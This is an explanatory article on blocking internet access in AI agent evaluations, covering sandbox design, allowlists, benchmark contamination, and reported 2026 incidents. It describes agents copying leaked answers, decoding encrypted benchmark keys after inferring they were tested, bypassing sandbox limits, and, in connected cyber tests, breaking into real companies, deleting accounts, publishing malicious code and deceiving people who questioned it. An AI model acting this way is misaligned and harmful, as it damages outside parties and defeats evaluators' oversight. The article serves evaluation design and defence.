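# Default-deny internet access in AI agent evaluations, with allowlists and recorded data as alternatives

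## What does "no internet access by default" mean in an agent evaluation?

An agent evaluation is a test in which an AI model works through a task by running commands or using tools over many steps. Because the model writes the commands, the test's designers have to decide which outside computers those commands may contact. Many evaluators now start from default-deny, a rule that blocks every connection not explicitly permitted. If a task needs outside material, the designers either allow connections to a few named sites or put a copy of the material into the test beforehand.

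The rule applies to the environment where the agent's commands run. The rest of the evaluation software usually stays online, including the part that calls the model.

### One command, from the model to the sandbox and back

In a short coding task, an agent might be given a folder containing a Python program that sorts a list of dates incorrectly and a test that fails because of the bug. The agent has to make the test pass. The model typically runs on its developer's servers and only produces output. The folder is in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine where the agent's commands run. (A container is a walled-off part of an operating system with its own files and processes.) A trusted program called the harness calls the model, passes its commands to the sandbox and scores the result.

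The harness first sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools, one of which runs shell commands. The model replies with a request to use that tool to run the failing test. The harness runs the command in the sandbox and sends the output, including the error message, to the model in the next call. In its next replies, the model might request commands to display the program, change a line and then run the test again. When the model stops or reaches a limit, the harness scores the work, perhaps with further tests that the agent never saw.

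Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, follows this pattern. The *Sandboxing* page of its manual describes an even smaller task, in which the model has to find out whether a folder contains a file named bar.txt. The code of the file-listing tool runs in the harness's own process, and a single line of it passes the listing command into the container. AISI points out that when a task has a sandbox, only the work that a tool requests through the sandbox interface happens there, and the tool itself stays outside. A custom tool whose own code downloads a web page can therefore still do so when the sandbox has no connection.

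### Why the model stays reachable when the sandbox is offline

The sandbox in the coding task needs no route to the model, which may run in a data centre on another continent, because the harness calls the model from outside the sandbox. *Sandbox Network Isolation*, from the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), describes this division for Hawk, METR's platform for running Inspect evaluations, and calls the harness the runner. The runner has open internet access because it must reach the model and install software. The sandbox has neither a key for the model provider's service nor the address of the gateway that handles model calls. Even the runner uses a short-lived token instead of the provider's key.

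The harness still has to send commands to a sandbox that has no network. It normally does this through the control interface of the software that manages the containers, much as an administrator can start a program inside a container from the host machine. On Hawk, that software is Kubernetes, which manages containers across many servers, and METR notes that the sandbox's network rules do not affect this route. The harness sends files the same way. For example, a test item in Inspect can name a file in cloud storage, and the harness copies it into the sandbox, which could not download the file itself.

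In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, an August 2025 announcement, AISI presents the separation as a security feature, arguing that everything inside the sandbox starts with a command from outside it. The announcement also acknowledges that a sandboxed agent might in future target Inspect's own code with injection attacks, in which data sent to a program contains instructions that the program then carries out. AISI said it was considering defences. Calling the harness trusted therefore means that evaluators wrote it and control it, which does not prove that nothing in the sandbox can affect it.

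Some agents come as complete programs with their own loop for calling a model, and evaluators may run the whole program inside the sandbox. The sandbox then needs a connection to the model. When AISI tested one of these programs, OpenClaw, it initially blocked all external access except to internal relay servers that connected the agent to the model.

### Egress, allowlists and fixtures

Egress is any traffic that the agent can cause to leave the test environment. It includes requests that only fetch data, because even a request to read a web page sends the page's address, including anything the agent wrote into it, to someone else's server. Banning only uploads would therefore still allow a lot of egress.

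An allowlist names the destinations an agent may reach and blocks everything else, while a blocklist names the destinations it may not reach and leaves everything else open. If the allowlist for the coding task omits a site the agent needs, a connection fails and the run may be worthless, but if a blocklist omits a site the agent should never touch, the agent can reach it. AISI observes that evaluators can hardly predict which tools a model will need, how proficient it will be, or whether it will pursue misaligned goals. This uncertainty leads to mistakes in both kinds of list, but mistakes in an allowlist are mostly safer.

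A setting called "allowlist" does not guarantee this behaviour, because products treat an empty list differently. On Hawk, an empty list means no internet access. Docker, the container software company, explains in *Network policies* that an empty allow list in its sandboxes leaves open every destination not named in a deny rule. Adding a single allow rule there blocks all other destinations. E2B, a cloud sandbox service, requires users who allow sites by name to add a second rule denying all other traffic. An address on both E2B's allow and deny lists is allowed.

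Computers connect to numerical addresses, so a program must first use the Domain Name System (DNS) to look up the address of a site such as pypi.org. That lookup is itself a message to a server, possibly one outside the test, and a filter that permits sites by name has to handle it. When an allowlist on E2B contains a site name, the service also permits all traffic, not just lookups, to 8.8.8.8, a public DNS server that Google runs. The server does not appear in the allowlist, so an evaluator who read only the allowlist would not know that the sandbox can reach it. Adding the server to the deny list does not block it, but a separate DNS setting does.

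Evaluators often enforce an allowlist with an egress proxy, a server that receives the agent's outgoing requests and forwards or refuses each one. The proxy sits outside the sandbox because an agent may have full control of its sandbox and could then edit any rules stored there.

A fixture removes the need for a connection. It is data that someone prepared or recorded before the test, which the agent receives in place of a live source. Suppose the date-sorting program also had to skip public holidays, and normally got them from a web service. The designer could save one year's list and put it in the folder. In *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, Black, Arbeid and colleagues advise people who submit tests to AISI to consider imitating a changeable site or service, or replacing it with a static version. They recommend this because websites change and they want the same model to get the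 same score each time, not for security.

### The four usual network settings

Most choices about a sandbox's network come down to four settings. The examples in the table draw on METR's documentation for Hawk.

| Setting | What commands in the sandbox can reach | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No network at all | Nothing, including DNS and the test's other containers | A container that holds hidden tests or reference solutions |
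| Same test only | Other containers that belong to the same test | An agent's container and a game server that it plays against |
| Named hosts | Outside hosts on an allowlist | The two sites from which Python packages come |
| Whole internet | Any public host | A task that depends on live websites |

The date-sorting task needs no network if the sandbox already contains Python and the test software. An exercise in which the agent attacks a practice server needs a connection between two containers, but not the internet. Hawk's default is close to the "same test only" row. A sandbox with no configuration can reach only its sibling containers and the cluster's DNS server.

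These settings can differ between tasks in a single run. A sample configuration in METR's *Isolation Levels* lists an audio classification task with no internet access and a task named iclr_authors with full access, which it needs. Within one sandbox, if Hawk gives one container internet access, every other container gets it too unless the designer explicitly sets that container to no network. A designer who gives the agent internet access and keeps the hidden tests in a separate container therefore has to set the test container to no network to keep it offline.

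The setting that allows "the whole internet" opens only the public internet. METR still blocks Hawk's sandboxes from reaching the private cloud network on which the platform runs, and one test item's sandbox cannot reach another's.

### Network access as one of three axes

AISI published a sandboxing protocol alongside its toolkit to help evaluators decide how much isolation a test needs. The protocol classifies isolation along three axes, which AISI defines as follows:

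- Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use, or whether it can execute code at all.
- Host isolation prevents the model from escaping the sandbox or compromising the machine that runs it.
- Network isolation controls the model's interaction with external systems, including the internet.

Default-deny internet access belongs to the network axis and implies little about the other two. A sandbox with no internet connection may still be an ordinary container that shares the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, while a heavily fortified virtual machine may have full internet access. Hawk lets evaluators choose internet access and the type of sandbox separately, and they might use one to compensate for the other. For example, according to METR's documentation, Hawk's hardened sandboxes cannot use a graphics processor, so a task that needs one has to run in an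 ordinary container. If that task also runs untrusted code, METR advises compensating with other measures, such as cutting off the internet or having people approve the agent's actions.

The axes partly depend on one another. An agent that broke out of its container could have whatever connections the host machine has, so network rules are effective only if the host isolation holds. Tooling also matters because some tools, such as web search, can run on the model provider's servers, where the sandbox's network rules do not apply.

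### Tools that start closed and tools that start open

According to their documentation as of October 2026, evaluation platforms and general sandbox services have opposite defaults for internet access. On Hawk, every sandbox starts without it. At the isolation level that METR calls `standard`, a task's author can open the whole internet with one line in the task's own files. At `strict`, only the configuration of the whole run can open it, and a task that requests internet access fails at the start if the run allows none. Runs use `standard` unless the platform's operator has chosen otherwise, so the default doesn't guarantee that a particular task runs offline, especially one that somebody else wrote.

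E2B gives every sandbox outbound internet access by default. A customer can turn it off with one parameter or restrict it with lists. Vercel, a web-hosting company with a similar product, also defaults to unrestricted access but suggests locking down the network for untrusted or AI-generated code. Docker's hosted sandboxes default to a policy named Open, which permits any host. Docker also offers a policy named Balanced, which permits a curated set of hosts. Users choose the policy for Docker sandboxes on their own machines.

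This is probably because these services cater to software developers, whose programs often need the web, whereas Hawk exists to run tests. The services have the controls an evaluator needs, but the evaluator has to remember to use them and keep them in place. On E2B, changing a running sandbox's network settings replaces the old rules instead of adding to them, and an update with no rules clears every allow and deny rule set when the sandbox was created.

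In Inspect's Docker sandboxes, the default network access depends on whether the task has its own Compose file, which describes a set of containers. If it doesn't, Inspect generates one that gives the sandbox no network. Many tasks do have their own file, which completely replaces the generated one, including the setting that turns the network off. Docker's own default is a network with outbound internet access, so a designer who writes a Compose file only to raise a memory limit also gives the agent internet access, unless the file contains `network_mode: none`. AISI tells designers to include that line when a task needs no network.

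On Hawk's Kubernetes clusters, by contrast, a Compose file that omits all network settings produces a sandbox with no internet access. METR also lets evaluators run tasks with Docker on their own machines, where Docker's rules apply and the same file produces a sandbox with open access. METR warns that its guarantees do not carry over to other sandbox providers and advises checking each provider's isolation before relying on it.

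## How does internet access distort the result of an evaluation?

An evaluation score is meant to show how well an agent can do a certain kind of task. Open internet access can distort the score in three ways. The agent may find the test's answer on a public page and copy it. It may find information from after the task's intended date, such as the official fix for an old bug it has to repair. The websites it uses may also change between runs, so that the runs are not really the same test.

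Evaluators use "contamination" to mean any access a model has to a test's answers. The older form happens in training, when the model learns from text that contains the answers. An agent with internet access can also come across them during the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that this can happen even on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) released after the model, and so too late to be in its training data.

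### Copying the published answer

*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether agents can write software documentation for users. Each of its 292 items gives the agent a copy of a real open-source project from before a change, along with either the code change or a user's report that the documentation is missing something. The agent has to edit the documentation, or leave it alone if no edit is needed. The projects are public, and so is the documentation their maintainers eventually wrote, so Liu and colleagues masked the projects' identities.

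The masking often failed. In an audit of an earlier version of the benchmark, 31% of runs had retrieved the source pull request, the public page where developers had proposed the original change. In a further 6%, the agent copied from the records of other agents' earlier runs, which it could reach because the agents shared a host machine. Blocking the internet would not have prevented that copying. The runs had to be separated from each other.

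Liu and colleagues now run each attempt in a fresh container whose only connection is to the model provider. They also use software to flag edits that closely resemble the maintainers' version. They reviewed every alert the software kept and found no confirmed cases of copying. This suggests that the sealed environment works, although the two results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier 31% was a measure of retrievals and the later check was for copied text.

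### How lookups become extra points

Suppose that a test marks each run as a pass or a fail. In 31% of runs the agent finds the answer and always passes, and in the other 69% it passes 40% of the time. Its score is then:

0.31 × 1.00 + 0.69 × 0.40 = 0.31 + 0.276 = 0.586, or 58.6%

Only the 31% comes from DoGBench. The two pass rates are invented, and DoGBench grades edits against a list of criteria instead of simply passing or failing them.

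It is tempting to conclude that the agent's real score is 40% and that the internet added 18.6 points. That requires another assumption, which is that the agent would also have passed 40% of the runs in which it found the answer. Agents might look up mostly the tasks they can't do, or mostly famous and easy ones. The same 58.6% is compatible with quite different levels of skill:

| How often the agent would have passed the looked-up 31% without help | Score without lookups | Points added by lookups |
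| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 27.6% | 31.0 |
| 40% of the time | 40.0% | 18.6 |
| Always | 58.6% | 0 |

Lookups can also change which agent appears better. If a second agent has the same 40% pass rate without lookups but finds the answer online in only 3% of runs, it scores 41.8%. The first agent leads by almost 17 points, although the two are equally good at the task.

### What happens when the answers are out of reach

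To learn which row of the table applies, an evaluator can remove the source of the answers and repeat the questions. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a study from the data company Scale AI, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) did this with three agents from the AI search company Perplexity. They used three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, which tests short facts; and GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. They logged every page the agents retrieved and flagged a page if it was on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and had the benchmark's name in its address.

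The agents retrieved such a page for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA questions. Hugging Face restricts access to the official copy of HLE, but other users had uploaded open copies that included the answers. In one logged run, an agent compared its own wrong answer with the one in the dataset, then submitted the dataset's answer.

On HLE and SimpleQA, the agents did better on the flagged questions than on the rest, but the flagged questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and asked the flagged questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole HLE score is only about half a point. Han and colleagues argue that small differences matter on HLE, where OpenAI's o3 beat its o4-mini by 2.2 points, though half a point would not have reversed that order. Their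 detector recognised only one site, so actual contamination was probably higher.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked for leaked answers on any site. The researchers ran Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, on six medical benchmarks and had another model judge whether the retrieved pages gave the answer away. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. After finding a published answer, the agent usually answered correctly. On MedQA, which comes from the US medical licensing exam, its provisional answer was correct 8% of the time at the step when it found the published answer and 90% of the time at the next step. Part of this jump comes from the scoring, which counted a step with no provisional answer as wrong.

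One paper concludes that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure seems to come from a 149-question subset of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on questions for which its searches returned no suspicious web addresses. The comparison assumes that both groups of questions were equally hard. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 percentage points to its score.

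Their test of Google's Gemini Deep Research comes close to the bottom row of the table. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Gemini visited a page that contained the question and the correct answer. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it. Gemini could already answer almost every question without search, so the leaked answers could raise its score only slightly. An evaluator who knows only how often an agent found the answers can't tell how much its score rose.

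Anthropic had to correct one of its own results for this reason. Its model Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 86.81% in a multi-agent set-up on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Improved detection software then flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic added the leaks to its blocklist and reran those problems. The model still got 8 of them right, so its score fell by three problems, to 86.57%.

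Most of the contamination in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp results came from papers and blog posts that had published answers, according to pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings. In two runs, however, the model inferred that it might be in a test, identified the benchmark and decoded its encrypted answers. It obtained all 1,266 of them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*. This had little effect on the score only because it happened so rarely. An agent that did it in every run could score close to 100% without answering any question in the intended way.

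### Information from after the task's date

Many coding and security benchmarks reuse old problems. The agent receives a program from before a bug was fixed and has to fix the bug itself. The original fix is usually online by the time the agent is evaluated.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to repair a flaw in the software package xz. The agent's first four actions after reading the bug report were web requests, the last of which opened the official fix. It then submitted a repair that cited this page and passed both the check for the original flaw and the developers' own test. Le and colleagues warn that copied fixes like this can also be used as examples of success in training, because developers increasingly train new models on runs that passed.

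Le and colleagues also surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets that researchers use to test how well models patch vulnerabilities. None enforced isolation at the network level, but only five were built for agents, so the fair count is none out of five. Of the other eight, some serve older repair tools and others are collections of vulnerability records. Two of the five, PatchAgent and Agentless, keep the agent off the web by restricting what it can do, but not with a network rule. SWE-bench and MultiSWE-bench leave network isolation to whoever runs them, and SEC-bench's containers permit outbound connections by default. Le and colleagues examined how the benchmarks were designed and did not rerun them, so the survey shows that agents could reach the fixes, not how often they did.

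CAISI built a tool that uses language models to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating, and people then checked each apparent success. Cybench consists of 40 hacking exercises from past competitions, and contestants often posted walkthroughs. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 used a solution from the web to solve an exercise in three instances, and o3 did so in one. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bugs from software libraries, o3 read a newer version of the code in two of 498 tasks. CAISI had allowed internet access on this benchmark so that agents could install the software packages they needed.

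CAISI's figure of 2 in 498 is far lower than the 31% reported by Liu and colleagues, but the tasks and models differ. CAISI also counted only runs in which the lookup led to a successful solution, while Liu and colleagues counted every run that retrieved the page. CAISI cautions that its tool may have missed cases.

Han and colleagues tried to measure the effect of later information directly by limiting the agents' searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search but well above those without search. Pages published after the release therefore seem to have helped, though much of the benefit of searching came from older ones. This is weaker evidence than the Hugging Face experiment because the date filter relies on information that websites supply about their pages, which is sometimes missing.

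Blocking internet access does not remove later information that is already in the sandbox. In another run that Le and colleagues describe, the agent found a closely matching fix in the project's version history, which the evaluators had deliberately left in place for that experiment. CAISI once discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution in a configuration file. Designers have to remove such information from the task's files as well as block the network.

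### When two runs are not the same test

Even an agent that never finds an answer key can get a different score next month because the web has changed. For this reason, AISI advised replacing changeable websites with static versions. Researchers have measured this distortion less than the other two, but their studies include several examples of how it happens.

Benchmark answers spread across the web over time. Wang and colleagues found the strongest signs of contamination on the older medical benchmarks, probably because exam-preparation sites and forums have had longer to copy them. An unchanged agent with search might therefore score higher on an old benchmark when it is tested again later. Pages containing the answers can also disappear. Han and colleagues asked for several open copies of HLE to be removed or restricted, and acknowledge that this may make their own study harder to reproduce.

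Agents can add to the web. Anthropic reports in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* that some online shops automatically create a permanent page from whatever a visitor searches for, even if no product matches. An agent that types part of a test question into such a site may leave a page for later agents to find.

Evaluators can also differ in whether they allow internet access. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. It discovered the difference by reading transcripts that the others had posted, since the benchmark's documentation did not clearly state a preferred setting. Readers comparing the published scores could not easily have known about it. Wang and colleagues recommend that all agents search the same closed collection of material, so that differences in their scores come from the agents.

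### When looking things up is the skill under test

It might seem unfair to penalise an agent for looking things up, since programmers and doctors do so routinely. Liu and colleagues accept that internet access can help documentation agents in ordinary use. CAISI accepts that full access is sometimes necessary for a task, or the most realistic way to measure what a model can do.

The argument holds if the score is supposed to measure work with search and the agent could find the same material in real use. Reading a programming language's manual meets both conditions. The argument fails if the material exists only because the task is a test, like an answer key, or only because the task is old. CAISI argues that an agent working on a real new bug could not look ahead to somebody else's fix for it.

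A company that runs an outdated version of a library may want an agent to find the existing fix and apply it, and a test of that skill should let the agent search. But a high score on that test would be weak evidence that the agent can repair a flaw nobody has fixed yet. Le and colleagues similarly conclude that web tools should be off by default in benchmarks of historical bugs, and on only when the benchmark claims to measure tool use.

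Han and colleagues recommend testing search agents on benchmarks made for search, such as BrowseComp, instead of on HLE or SimpleQA. Agents are meant to search on these benchmarks, but a search can still return material they should not use, as Anthropic's 11 flagged problems show.

It is sometimes unclear whether finding an answer online should count as contamination. Valyu Deep Research, a commercial agent that seems to search selected sources such as the medical literature database PubMed, had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%. Wang and colleagues treat this as contamination, but a doctor would also want such an agent to find the study that answers a medical question. Whether this should count as contamination depends on whether the benchmark is supposed to test finding the evidence or reasoning about it.

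### Why an instruction is weaker than a block

Agents don't always obey when an evaluator leaves the connection open and tells them not to look for answers. AISI defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly forbid. In its cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs for each model, the cheating rate ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These rates cover several tactics, only one of which was searching the web for answers.

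Models also cheat in different ways. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models tended to bypass sandbox restrictions. If a test bans searching but leaves it possible, the score partly measures obedience, because a model that ignores the ban can outscore an equally capable model that obeys it.

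Instructions about what agents may look up are also hard to write. CAISI found that it had never told agents not to look up Cybench walkthroughs. On another security benchmark, it had forbidden them to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although it considered downloading the affected program's source code reasonable. It has since rewritten both sets of instructions, and advises evaluators to enforce such rules by reviewing transcripts or automatically failing runs that break them.

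However, reviews miss some cases. Measured against human judgements on one benchmark, Wang and colleagues' detector of leaked answers caught 83% of them. Anthropic's original software missed three unintended solutions in its best single-agent BrowseComp run. Evaluators must also decide what to do with a contaminated run. Anthropic marked those three solutions as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent test, it reran the flagged problems instead, and the model solved most of them properly, so marking a contaminated answer as wrong may understate what a model can do. Blocking the connection prevents the lookup, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess what the agent would have done without it.

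The block has to cover the sandbox's network because, as Le and colleagues note, an agent without search tools can still download pages with ordinary shell commands. A blocklist of known answer sites is also incomplete, because copies of the answers appear on other sites.

When a task needs some outside access, the evaluator still has to tell the agent what is forbidden. In its cybersecurity tests, CAISI saw agents consult software documentation and FactorDB, a public database of factored numbers that helps with code-breaking exercises. An evaluator can allow those sites by name, but this also lets the agent read any walkthrough that a permitted site hosts, so the evaluator has to check the transcripts too.

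## What have connected evaluations done to people and systems outside the test?

An agent that looks up an answer distorts only its own score, but an internet connection also lets it act on other people's systems. In 2026, agents in several evaluations did so. The best-documented cases come from cybersecurity tests, in which the agent has to attack something. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the designers hide secret information (the flag) on a practice machine and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Evaluators often run them without the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking in released products, to measure everything the model can do.

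AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in the tests that went wrong in July 2026. Anthropic had believed its test environments had no internet access, but discovered that month that some did.

### AISI's tests with the internet open

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, one existing and one new. Cyber ranges are simulated networks built for hacking exercises. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs across the two ranges. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that isolated it from AISI's other systems. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would.

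AISI found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. According to AISI's technical report, quoted at length in Willison (2026), a Mythos 5 agent found a public open-source project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise, and proposed a change containing harmful code. It then invented people to vouch for the change, and sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. When somebody warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a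 new identity.

One of the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the software, refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

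Open internet access also let agents in separate runs interact. One agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. In its own account of the tests, OpenAI (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. GPT-5.6 Sol also made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code, though there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it.

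### How AISI noticed, and what it blames

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitor designed to watch this evaluation as it ran, so the activity might have gone on for longer if the agent had used only ordinary connections.

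According to AISI, the agent had a difficult goal and kept looking for other ways to reach it. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, explains that some runs on the harder range mistakenly received the instructions for the other range, so the agent wrongly believed that it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. However, AISI says agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the right instructions, so the mistake is only part of the explanation.

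AISI also blames its own decisions about access and monitoring. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the connection. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the simulated networks that agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but contained no rules for the open internet. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including AISI's decision to disable some of the developers' safeguards.

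Unlike the other causes, the open connection was necessary for all 19 actions. No agent tried or needed to break out of its virtual machine. AISI has since tightened its rules for granting access.

### Anthropic's tests with the internet supposedly closed

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed a separate incident at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later described that incident, in which the company's agents had bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet. Anthropic began to check its own records two days after the disclosure.

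Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three outside organisations. The six runs involved test environments from Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers. Anthropic had told Claude in every prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

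The first incident accounts for four of the six runs. Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user in a fictional company's chat application, and the company had almost the same name as a real one. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent attacked the practice target for about 1,800 actions without finding the user's name. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found the real company's website. It downloaded users' email addresses, read private data and deleted a user account, and stopped only when the site's server no longer responded. Across the four runs, agents obtained login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic considers this the most serious impact found in its July review. In all four runs the agent eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

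In the second incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software.

The third case involved an unreleased research model. Its practice machine was set to run for only 24 hours and shut down while the agent was still working. The agent went looking for its target and reached the public internet. It tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy. It scanned about 9,000 targets and assumed that nearby machines belonged to other contestants in the exercise, but one belonged to a real company. The agent broke into that machine, downloaded files and installed a program for controlling it remotely. It eventually recognised the company's name, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack.

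Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations three days later. By the time it published its findings on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In AISI's case, outsiders had spotted the harmful code themselves.

### The case that the first search missed

In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident in a longer assessment of how its models had behaved. While collecting transcripts for an independent review by METR, Anthropic had found a set of runs that its July search had missed. One of these runs, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

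This agent had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It determined that the task was now impossible and tried to end the run, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness. It tried seven more times. Meanwhile, it found a route to the internet and gained administrator access to an outside party's machine, where it collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the agent used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process.

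Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents, now comprising seven runs, and no others of similar or worse severity. Less serious cases may exist, and Claude could have missed some. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. Anthropic did not know about the January case until August.

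In three of the four incidents, the agent reached outside systems after it had failed to find the flag or lost its target. Some of AISI's agents also believed they had no permitted way to finish. An open connection seems particularly risky when the task is unsolvable, because the agent has both a reason and the means to look elsewhere.

### One test company, several AI developers

Other developers had used Irregular's tests. OpenAI says Irregular told it on 29 July about an incident in which an OpenAI model mistook a real website for its fictional target. The model exploited a basic weakness, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular has not identified any effect beyond the site's own data.

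Meta confirmed that an evaluator's misconfiguration had given its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness at a company Meta did not name. The news outlet The Information also reported that the model altered that company's internal environment, but Meta has not confirmed this, according to ComplexDiscovery.

Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) notes that Google had been one of the few leading developers without such a disclosure. On 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. One company had the same name as the fictional target. In the other two cases, Gemini searched the web for that name and found public pages containing other companies' credentials, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies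 during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google says that Gemini stopped each time before doing further damage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's argument that it did not need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended.

Irregular, the test company, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the exercise simulated a malicious employee trying to steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular says it normally checks that a fictional name does not match a real company or website, but missed this match because the real domain was not widely known. The prompt gave the agent the target's addresses inside the simulation, and the agent stayed within it in the vast majority of runs.

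Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that they were hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of activity that looks like an attack. This is a fair explanation for a monitor that reads an agent's commands, but it is less convincing for one that watches network traffic, because any internet connection from an environment that is supposed to be sealed is a sign that something is wrong.

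Irregular also says the public disclosures all concern one underlying issue from a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic, however, reports that its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario and that the fourth came from another challenge. All four could still have come from one misconfiguration, but not from one scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that a common cause does not turn several incidents into one. He also says Irregular's post gives three incompatible explanations for the matching name: a human mistake, a domain too obscure to find, and a domain registered after the test was designed.

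Irregular has not published a total number of incidents, and adding up the developers' disclosures would not give one. Irregular says models from several of its customers attacked the same domain, so some disclosures probably describe the same victim. Anthropic's researchers also noticed accounts on the real company's site that they suspect other AI agents had left there.

A developer that hires an outside tester depends on settings it may never see. The earliest known case dates from January, and Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular, the tester, knew about the open connection until Anthropic's July review. By then Irregular's mistake had affected at least four developers. Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

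### Why 10 in 122 and 6 in 141,006 are not comparable rates

It is tempting to turn the two main reviews into percentages:

AISI: 10 ÷ 122 = 8.2%

Anthropic, in July: 6 ÷ 141,006 = 0.0043%, or about one run in 23,500

The first figure is about 1,900 times the second, but this does not mean that opening the internet deliberately is that much riskier than leaving it open by accident.

The main problem is the denominator the reviewers used. All 122 of AISI's runs had an open connection, and all used one of two difficult exercises. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs because Claude could have obtained internet access in them, but that total gives little indication of how many agents had a working connection and a reason to use it. If, hypothetically, only 200 did, six incidents would be a rate of 3%; if 20,000 did, the rate would be 0.03%. Irregular's "fewer than 1 in 10,000" has the same weakness.

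The reviewers also used different criteria for which runs to count. AISI included unsuccessful attempts, as well as actions such as registering accounts with outside services. Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. Most of AISI's 10 runs would probably not meet Anthropic's criteria, and Anthropic's archive may contain runs that would meet AISI's.

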